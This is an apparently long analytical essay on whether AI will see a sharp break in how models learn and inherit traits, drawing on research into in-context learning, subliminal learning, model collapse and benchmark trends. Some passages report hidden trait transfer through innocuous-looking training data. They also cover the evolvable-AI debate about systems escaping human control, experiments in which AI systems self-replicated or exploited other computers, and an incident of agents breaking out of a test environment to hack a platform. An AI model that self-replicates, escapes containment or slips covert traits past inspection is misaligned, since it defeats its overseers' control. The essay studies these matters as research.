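The formula implies that networks should eventually memorize completely whenever that lowers the loss, but many levelled off partway. Gradually reducing the size of the weight updates brought some networks back to the predicted path, while others stalled again with longer training or a slightly different schedule. The complexity estimate was also clearly wrong in three conditions of the classification task, and the researchers corrected it by multiplying the size of the general program by five. Compressing a program with standard software gives at best a rough measure of how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

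The preference for simplicity weakens as networks get larger, which is the most important exception for the question of scale. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks' internal layers, the best-fitting β fell exponentially, so larger networks penalized complexity less and memorized more. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that a larger transformer had a higher threshold. The shift follows a smooth curve that a forecaster could extrapolate.

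The theory also applies only after a minimum amount of training, when a network can already carry out something close to one of the two strategies. It explains how weight training leads to one strategy or the other, but not how the network becomes able to learn from a prompt, which is what would count as a new learning process. The evidence from induction heads and from the plateaus that Kirsch and colleagues reported is more relevant to that question. It shows changes that can be abrupt during training but depend mostly on the data and training settings.

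### Flipped labels and model size

Nobody can write down the prior of a large language model's in-context learner, but researchers can write prompts that contradict it. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with swapped labels, so that every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words will label a new favourable review "positive", while a model that learns the rule from the examples will label it "negative".

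Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this experiment in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels. The largest models followed them, so they scored well below chance against the true labels. Large models were also better at learning from labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, made them rely more on the usual meaning of labels, so the result depends on later training as well as size.

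*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated the test on open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none learned to apply the reversed meanings correctly. This agrees with the earlier result for small models, but it does not show at what size the change occurs. The original comparison also had wide gaps in model size, such as the one between the two largest PaLM models, and its all-or-nothing scoring could make a gradual change look abrupt.

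*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently* (2024) gives one explanation, based on an analysis of simplified transformers. Smaller models rely mainly on the few most important features of the data, while larger ones also use many minor features. This makes the larger models more sensitive to whatever the prompt contains, including wrong labels. If this is right, the difference comes from how much a model can represent and should grow gradually with size.

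Another possibility is that the prior doesn't change at all, since under Bayes' rule two models with the same prior can give opposite answers if one updates more on each example. Suppose a small and a large model both start with odds of 99 to 1 for the usual meaning and are then given 16 flipped examples. If each example multiplies the odds for the reversed meaning by 1.2 in the small model, the total factor is about 18, and the usual meaning stays ahead by more than 5 to 1. If each example multiplies them by 1.5 in the large model, the total factor is about 660, and the reversed meaning leads by more than 6 to 1.

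Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording the odds after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples instead of only the final answer. The odds with no examples would give the prior, and the rate at which they change would measure how much the model learns from each example. To find out whether either quantity jumps with scale, researchers would need to repeat these measurements across closely spaced model sizes.

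## What AI systems pass on to later AI systems

AI developers use at least six routes to pass what one system learns on to later systems. Pope's claim that they already have an open channel between generations depends on how much of that learning survives the transfer.

| Channel | What it carries | Fidelity | What goes missing | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Everything the model learned in training | Exact | Only what it learned from prompts | Unlimited |
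| Adapters and merged models | Changes to a shared original | Exact for one adapter, diluted in a merge | Changes that cancel out | Very large, but built from existing parts |
| Distillation | A teacher's answers | Approximate | Skills that the chosen questions don't call on | Mostly within the teacher's range |
| Model-written training data | Text | Approximate | Rare cases | Tends to shrink |
| Stored memories and skills | Notes, prompts and short programs | Exact as text | Whatever the agent can't put into words or code | Open-ended |
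| AI-written code and research | New designs, training methods and findings | Exact as text | The experience behind the result | Open-ended |

### Copies, adapters and merges

A model's weights are numbers in a file that a computer can copy without error. With 16 bits per parameter, just ten parameters have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings, or about 10⁴⁸. That is more than the 3.5 × 10⁴³ bacteria in the estimate for DNA, so weights easily pass the test for unlimited heredity, even though most settings produce gibberish.

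Exact copies add nothing new, so developers modify them. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, known as an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result as

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights. B and A, which together form the adapter, are two much narrower tables that training adjusts. Their width r is called the rank, and α scales the adapter's effect. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536. Developers can therefore share what a model learned in fine-tuning as a small file, which others can attach to their own copy of the original model.

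A merge combines several models, for instance by averaging their weights. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.4 in one parent and left it unchanged in the other, an equal average keeps a rise of 0.2. Equal and opposite changes cancel out. *Evolutionary Model Merge* describes how the company Sakana AI used repeated variation and selection to search for better ways to merge models. The search varied the mixing proportions and the route that information takes through the parents' layers. Without any further training, it produced a Japanese language model that could reason mathematically. Merging combines what the parents learned separately but adds no new training experience.

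### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, often to get a smaller or cheaper system. One would expect the student to inherit only what the outputs show. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can inherit more, and called the effect subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

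1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as the panda.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter discards every answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, whose teacher had no such instruction.

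The effect appeared again and was stronger for politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher required to love Donald Trump, a Qwen model named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Inspecting the numbers would hardly have revealed a preference. A classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

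The preferences did not always transfer accurately, however. With elephants, dogs and tigers, the Qwen student became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and a Ministral model hardly responded to any teacher. Chess moves transmitted the preferences more weakly than numbers did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used 30 favourite colours to map another kind of error, in which a teacher's trait reaches the student as a different trait, and found that these substitutions fall into clusters.

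The numbers contain nothing about animals, so what the student learns about animals from them depends on its inductive bias. Nief and colleagues altered that bias by changing the rank of the adapter. As the rank increased, the transfer generally got stronger and then weaker, and it disappeared when training could adjust all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks training produces an entangled solution, in which the student matches the teacher's numbers and also acquires the teacher's preference. A student with more freedom can presumably match the numbers without acquiring the preference.

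The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (standing instructions) as in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel.

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher and student had to share an original model or behave alike for a trait to pass between them. But in the later *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some whose models differed in size or came from different families.

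### Ten generations of number sequences

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether such a trait survives more than one step. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the results. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next, and the process continued for ten generations in each of three lineages. Since every copy started from the same original model, the preference could pass between them only through the numbers.

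When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers always mentioned owls. The next generation did so in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the large initial drop, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate. Nothing in these chains selected for the preference or added to it, so in terms of the growth equation for culture, there was only loss.

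A test of behaviour can miss a trait that a model has inherited. With an empty system prompt, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction that owl training had produced. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model, the original model began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

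These rates describe favourable cases, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for how much of their output passed the filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, so its students had few number sequences to learn from, and its lineage died out.

### What model-written text loses

Ordinary text from a model carries far more than number sequences do, but rare material tends to disappear. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 describes an unusual case, and each model in a chain trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the proportions it saw, the first batch has a 37% chance of containing no example of the case. By the tenth batch, the chance that the case has disappeared is about 84%, and once gone, it cannot return unless someone adds other data.

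Ilia Shumailov and colleagues observed such a loss in real models, and researchers now call it model collapse. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a process in which each retraining removes more of the distribution's tails. Work that Vo and colleagues cite shows that developers can avoid collapse by combining model-written data with real data.

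Losing rare cases from the training text could change how later models generalize. Bandel and colleagues suggested that large networks stop relying on the word-overlap shortcut because they learn from the few sentence pairs that contradict it. If those pairs were missing from the training text, a later network might keep using the shortcut even with the same inductive bias as its predecessor.

A chain of models, each trained on text from the one before, is also a case of iterated learning, so each model's bias can change the text further. Vo and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roe and colleagues that followed seven traits through repeated rounds of training on model-written text. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse.

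### Agents that improve on their predecessors

Accumulation requires later learners to improve on what they inherit. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets a strict test that requires a chain of G generations, each with T steps of experience, to end up better than a single learner with all G × T steps.

The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In one task, the agent had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to reach goals in the right order on a 7 × 7 grid while seeing only nine cells at a time. In the last, it had to find a short route between cities whose locations were at least partly hidden.

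In one version of the experiment, all generations had the same frozen weights and learned in context. Cook and colleagues had trained these weights with an imperfect demonstrator that the agent could see less and less often, so the agent learned both to copy the demonstrator and to act without it. In the tests, the best agent of the previous generation replaced the demonstrator. In the other version, each generation started from random weights and could watch its best predecessor less and less often during training.

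Both versions beat the single learner. On the digit task, agents that started from random weights and learned from one earlier generation outperformed a single learner that trained for as long as five generations. The single learner had settled too early on a mediocre strategy. Resetting part of a network during training also helped, and combining resets with inheritance worked best, so some of the benefit may come from starting afresh.

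On the digit task, agents whose demonstrators had been too accurate relied on copying and accumulated less improvement across generations, while agents with very erratic demonstrators learned too little about learning from others. The architecture and learning algorithm stayed the same across generations, so the improvement along each chain did not require a new inductive bias. However, Cook and colleagues picked the best agent in each generation, and the tasks had fixed solutions, which limited how far agents could improve.

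Agents built on language models can pass on notes and programs instead of demonstrations. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. If a later agent loads these files, it can start where the earlier one stopped instead of losing what that agent learned in context.

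*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that passes on code. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Better coding agents can write better modifications, so one improvement can lead to others, unlike in the owl lineages.

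AI-written code can also directly change the inductive bias of later learners. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. A new optimizer or architecture from such a search could make later networks that use it generalize differently, even from the same training data.

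### Evolvable AI as a possible major transition

In April 2026 Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI could bring about a new major transition. They focus on "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

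Tierra, a digital ecosystem that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, illustrates what the ecosystem scenario could produce. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody gave them a goal. As The Brighter Side of News recounts, parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed.

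Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. An AI system can write learned improvements back into what it passes on. It could also search public code for functions it lacks, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages. They see three early signs of a major transition: AI is growing more complex, adapters and merge recipes provide a new form of heredity, and teams of agents work as a unit. They also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit their evolution.

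Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) objects that the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. Szathmáry's own 2015 account supports this caution, because he held that nobody could tell at the time whether a transition would be major or limited.

The three also propose that human-level intelligence may be a less important milestone than the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity. If that threshold resembles the one in the growth of culture, AI could cross it without any sudden gain in ability.

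### Boudry's objection and the reply

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but doubts that it is close. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. People chose the tests that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring, although Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present the system as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry also does not think that selection becomes blind when many companies and users modify models for their own purposes. Thousands of people domesticated dogs by breeding them without any central plan.

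The April paper points to a weakness in this comparison. Breeders select animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help them escape, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent may be able to write code and run it on other computers.

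In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They add that even breeders can make mistakes, because they judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million uses would produce about 100. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that such abilities could make an ecosystem possible.

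In *What Does AI Want?*, a further response, Boudry objects that precaution has drawbacks of its own and that dog breeders never understood genetics either. He also argues that AI systems don't deceive people in the biological sense, because whether a model gets copied doesn't depend on whether it misleads anyone. A reader commenting on the essay sees functional self-preservation and replication in the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evolution would also require later copies to inherit differences that helped earlier ones spread.

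Boudry has the better case about the present, since people still set the criteria in the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems. But inheritance still matters. Farmers turned a wild grass into maize by choosing which plants to sow, and developers could likewise transform AI while keeping control of its reproduction.

Rana and Singh consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They would assess five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

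- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether prompts, memories, code or other changes persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, markets or other pressures favour some variants
- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through browsers or cloud computers

The owl lineages, for example, had inheritance and variation, but the researchers initiated every copy and nothing favoured the models with the strongest preference for owls. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, and would ban agents from deploying themselves without supervision. Most of their proposed thresholds are yes-or-no conditions. Rana and Singh give no figure for how much heritable variation or selection pressure would be too much.

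### Whether humans and AI could reproduce as one unit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) applies the narrower idea of a major transition, in which a new kind of individual appears. For humans and AI to form such an individual, human–AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce as pairs and have offspring that resemble them. In Rainey's simple example, society requires everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device receives the algorithms from the parents' devices. Natural selection could then favour some combinations of person and device over others.

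In this example a social rule supplies the heredity that the pairs lack. Rainey calls such outside support ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on red and green bacteria. Sixty small wells each started with equal numbers of the two colours. Every 48 hours, researchers selected 30 wells and used each to start two new wells with about 100 cells apiece. When they selected at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they selected the wells with the most even mixture, both colours survived because selection among wells overcame competition within them. The experiment does not address whether any society would adopt the rule about devices.

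Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that developers retrain today's language models and the models affect how people live, but the combination of human and AI has no offspring. Rainey says a new individual could arise if AI systems formed their own evolving lineages and then became dependent on humans, as bacteria once did on their host cells, or if parents reliably passed AI systems on to their children. Rainey thinks companies might change in a similar way. If an AI system contained a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and form a firm much like the original.

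Rainey warns that humans in such a composite could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but subordinate to its nucleus.

Rainey's test misses some changes in inheritance. Language created no new individual, but it greatly changed what people could learn from earlier generations. AI systems could similarly gain a powerful new channel of inheritance without reproducing jointly with humans.

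### Collectives of agents

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues consider how groups of AI agents could keep producing something new. They argue that the main limit on AI progress is shifting from absorbing data to generating it. For example, they say an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its outcome, which helped lead to quantum physics.

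Agents can create new experiences for one another. A program that starts by playing only grandmasters never wins, so it gets no reward to learn from, but when it plays copies of itself, its opponents improve along with it. Such contests eventually stop producing anything new, because in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players converge on a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think continuing innovation also needs cooperation, social learning and larger units that coordinate smaller ones. They wrote in 2024 that multi-agent algorithms had not yet achieved continuing innovation.

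Larger units can also limit innovation. More intelligent members are more useful to a collective but harder to control. In many earlier transitions, the members became simpler, as in social insects, whose specialized castes have smaller brains. Human societies have so far been different because people move freely between overlapping groups. If AI collectives developed as insect colonies did, individual models might become simpler while the collective became more capable. A forecaster who measured only individual models would mistake this for a decline.

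## Signs that would mark a comparable break in AI

Szathmáry thinks that nobody living through a transition could tell whether it would prove major. People could still watch for the kinds of change that made past transitions important. Barron and colleagues would look for a change in what can evolve next, however ordinary the change seems. They compare the step from one brain structure to another with the difference between a finite-state machine and a Turing machine, two abstract computers that differ mainly in memory. A finite-state machine with ten states can track at most ten levels of nested brackets, however many examples it gets, while a Turing machine has unlimited memory and can handle any depth.

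A comparable break in AI would change what systems can learn or what they can pass on. The table lists five signs of such a break. The first two concern a single learner, and the other three concern inheritance.

| Sign | How to measure it | What could mimic it | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different generalization from identical ambiguous data | Train networks of many sizes on the same examples and test them where the rules disagree | Unequal training, an unusual random seed, or wide gaps between sizes | Preferences change with size, but the clearest jump comes from very small networks that add numbers |
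| New kinds of task become learnable from the same data | Count the examples that each size needs to learn each task | Similar tasks in the pretraining data, or all-or-nothing scoring | In-context learning can appear abruptly during training, but at a predictable point in every size tested |
| Retained knowledge outgrows losses without fresh human input | Run a chain of systems that learn only from their predecessors and their own experience | People who filter the output, or more compute for each generation | Chains of agents have improved on tasks with fixed solutions, with researchers picking the best agent each time |
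| Open-ended variety in what systems pass on | Check whether useful new kinds of skill keep appearing late in a long chain | Rewordings and recombinations of old skills | Weights and code allow enormous variety, but model-written text tends to lose rare cases |
| Later systems depend on the new channel | Train a system without its predecessors' contributions and measure how much worse it gets | Use of AI because it is cheap, when people could do the same work | Developers use AI-written code and data, which does not by itself show dependence |

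Human language could have produced the last three signs without the first, so a forecaster who tested only how networks generalize might miss a similar transition.

Tests of inheritance also need chains of many generations. In the growth equation for culture, populations just above and just below the threshold barely differed after ten generations, and noise could easily hide so small a difference.

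One sign would be dependence like that of mitochondria, which can no longer live outside a cell. A company that uses AI-written code to save money is not dependent in this sense, because it could hire programmers instead. It would be dependent if it could no longer build its next model without its current one.

### A test with closely spaced sizes

A researcher could look for the first sign with the English question task, in which the training sentences fit both "move the first auxiliary" and "move the auxiliary of the main clause". The test might use six networks, from 100 million to 249 million parameters, each about 20% larger than the last. They should differ in layer width rather than number of layers, because layers can only be added whole.

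The researcher trains 20 networks of each size on the same sentences until their preferences settle, giving each network a different random seed and a learning rate suited to its size. If the smaller networks reach the same preference as the larger ones but take longer, size affected how fast they learned and not which rule they ended up with.

Suppose about 20% of networks adopt the main-clause rule at every size up to 144 million parameters, and about 80% do from 173 million upwards. A jump would explain this, but so would a smooth curve:

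p(N) = a + (b − a) / (1 + (N₀/N)^k)

Here p is the share of networks that adopt the rule, N is the number of parameters, a and b are the shares before and after the change, N₀ is the size at which the change is half complete, and k is its steepness. With N₀ at 158 million and k at 30, the smooth curve and the jump make these predictions:

| Parameters | Steep slope | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 20% | 20% |
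| 144 million | 23% | 20% |
| 158 million | 50% | 20% or 80% |
| 173 million | 76% | 80% |
| 207 million | 80% | 80% |

Twenty networks per size are too few to distinguish 23% from 20%, so the researcher has to train 20 more networks with 158 million parameters each. About ten of them should adopt the main-clause rule if adoption changes gradually with size, and about four or about sixteen if it jumps.

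A result near ten out of twenty networks would show a steep slope. If the true share were 50%, a result of four or fewer, or sixteen or more, would occur only about 1% of the time, so it would be good evidence against this slope. With only five networks, the equivalent result (one or fewer, or four or more) would occur 38% of the time and would be very weak evidence.

Making the prediction before training the new networks matters because a curve with more adjustable constants can always fit old results better. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, applies the same principle to trends over time. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and compared their errors on later AI models, mainly those from the following six months. The curves included a straight line, several accelerating curves and two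 separate lines with a break between them.

Even a result of four or sixteen is consistent with a steeper slope. If the researcher keeps halving the gap between sizes, a true jump will keep its full height, while a slope will eventually show intermediate values. A jump is the limit of the smooth curve as k goes to infinity, so testing a finite number of sizes can't prove one. Forecasters don't need that proof, because developers rarely make their next model only 10% larger, and a preference that changes within such a small step will surprise them whether or not it passes through 50% on the way.

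The researcher should also record the probability that each network gives to both versions of a question. These probabilities would show whether individual networks drift towards the main-clause rule or only the number of networks favouring each rule changes. Recording them would also help avoid an apparent jump caused by counting a 51% preference as a complete win.

### Jumps measured in years

Training twenty copies of a leading model at each of several sizes would be extremely expensive, so forecasters often track the best results over time instead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.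 AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 of them contained discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In many cases, the trend before the jump was too irregular for a departure from it to mean much. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, produced jumps that were both large and clearly outside the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate.

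Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by ten or more years of progress. Chess programs' ratings rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend covered only two years.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve one expected. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially. If ship size had been following a faster, hyperbolic curve, as the record of British warships suggests, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

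*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady progress can cause a jump once it crosses a threshold. Early aircraft became faster and flew further every year, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first plane to cross nonstop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. This was a sudden leap in the record of Atlantic crossings, but a forecaster who had followed the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted it. Similarly, fine-tuning can reveal a model's ability before it appears in ordinary tests.

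Grace also found that jumps were more common in trends for individual product features, such as the size of ships. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress is smoothest in whatever developers are trying to improve. Inductive bias is closer to a feature than to overall performance, so smooth progress in chess ratings is weak evidence that bias also changes smoothly.

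In 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this pattern across trends is a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in an AI trend would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

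### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year.

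The trend line for reasoning models also starts about 5 points above the line for other models, which equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. That break is large enough to matter to a forecaster planning for the following year, but it is far smaller than the jumps that AI Impacts collected.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra's score fits the existing trend, because it falls within the 90% range around Epoch AI's projection for every date from September to early December 2026.

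Even a score above the range would be weak evidence of another break. If the trend never changed, each new record-holder would still have a 5% chance of scoring above it. With 13 record-holders, as many as the September trend line is based on, there would be a 49% chance that at least one scored above the range, if their deviations are independent.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates a score of 162 points for Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, with a 90% range from 159 to 166.

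AI Impacts' thresholds are poorly suited to a measure that rises this fast. A ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of 140 points above the trend, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart. An important change could fall far short of that threshold. Comparing a new score with the usual scatter around the trend is more informative.

### Why a break in the index does not identify a shift in bias

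Successive record-holding models are trained on different data, so comparing their scores doesn't test inductive bias, which requires holding the data constant. Around the September 2024 break, developers also let models do more computation before answering, trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning and had them produce reasoning text. These changes all came within a few months, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effects. Any of them could have raised scores without changing which rule a model infers from red balls and blue cubes.

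The acceleration was also uneven across measures. It appeared in the overall index, in a mathematics index and in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones automatically. It did not appear in WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change there would have been hard to detect.

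The way such an index works also hides differences in generalization. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models with the same θ have the same predicted chance on every question. If one solves problems by a general method and the other by recognizing familiar types, the formula treats any difference between them as error.

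A single number also does not show which areas the gains came from. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Claude Fable 5.1. A high score does not necessarily carry over to other work, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

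The index could also miss a real shift in bias. Two versions of RoBERTa had almost the same score on the standard test but very different scores on the sentence pairs that exposed the word-overlap shortcut. A combined index would have shown only a small improvement.

### AI systems that do AI research

Progress over calendar time is the right measure for detecting a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones. Such a loop should make each year's gain larger than the last, because better systems would speed up work on their successors.

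Epoch AI's September analysis did not show this pattern. The best score had risen roughly linearly since reasoning models arrived. A loop could still have started inside AI companies, because their internal systems might speed up research before any released model showed the effect.

In April, Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a hyperbola, which rises without limit by a fixed date, as a runaway loop might. Two straight lines with a break between them best predicted the three measures that had sped up. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data could not rule them out. Even a clear acceleration would be ambiguous unless spending on compute and staff had stayed the same.

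By a rough calculation, if AI systems did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is about 1.3 times as fast at a share of 25%, 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. A smooth rise in automation could therefore speed up research sharply as the share nears 100%, because the remaining human work limits the pace.

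Even such an acceleration would not count as the third sign in the table if people still chose the problems and judged the results. Researchers would also have to measure how much of what AI systems find reaches the next generation of models, because even many discoveries add little to cumulative knowledge if most are lost when the project ends.

### Proposals for autonomous learning

Some researchers want to build the missing kind of learning directly. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn essentially nothing once people start using them. Engineers collect the data, choose the training method and build a new model when conditions change. A toddler with a new toy does all this without engineers, sometimes by trying things out and sometimes by watching someone else.

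The proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does when it predicts text. System B learns from the results of its own actions. System M controls when to use each and which data to learn from, a job people do now. An outer process modelled on evolution would search for good starting points for all three, with each candidate system learning throughout its own lifetime.

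If it worked, this would be a new learning process in the sense used here, and its lasting memory would distinguish it from in-context learning. There are several reasons to doubt that it will work. The March 2026 paper is a roadmap, and Dupoux and colleagues list the lack of effective ways to build such systems at scale as an obstacle. They also acknowledge that learning by action often needs huge numbers of attempts and a well-specified reward, which real situations rarely provide. An evolutionary outer loop requires even more computation, because each candidate must go through a period of learning before anyone can evaluate it. And in the earlier research on inner and outer learners that Pope cites, removing nearly all of the inner loop made little difference.

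"Essentially nothing" is also too strong, because models learn from their prompts and agents can save notes for later. But in July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test built around a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI systems still struggled to improve through experience. Stronger models have come out since.

Autonomous learners would complicate the test for a shift in bias, because two systems that choose their own data will not see the same examples. A researcher could record everything one system encountered and train the other on the recording. A difference in how the two generalized came from their choice of data if it disappears after this training, and from how they learn if it persists.
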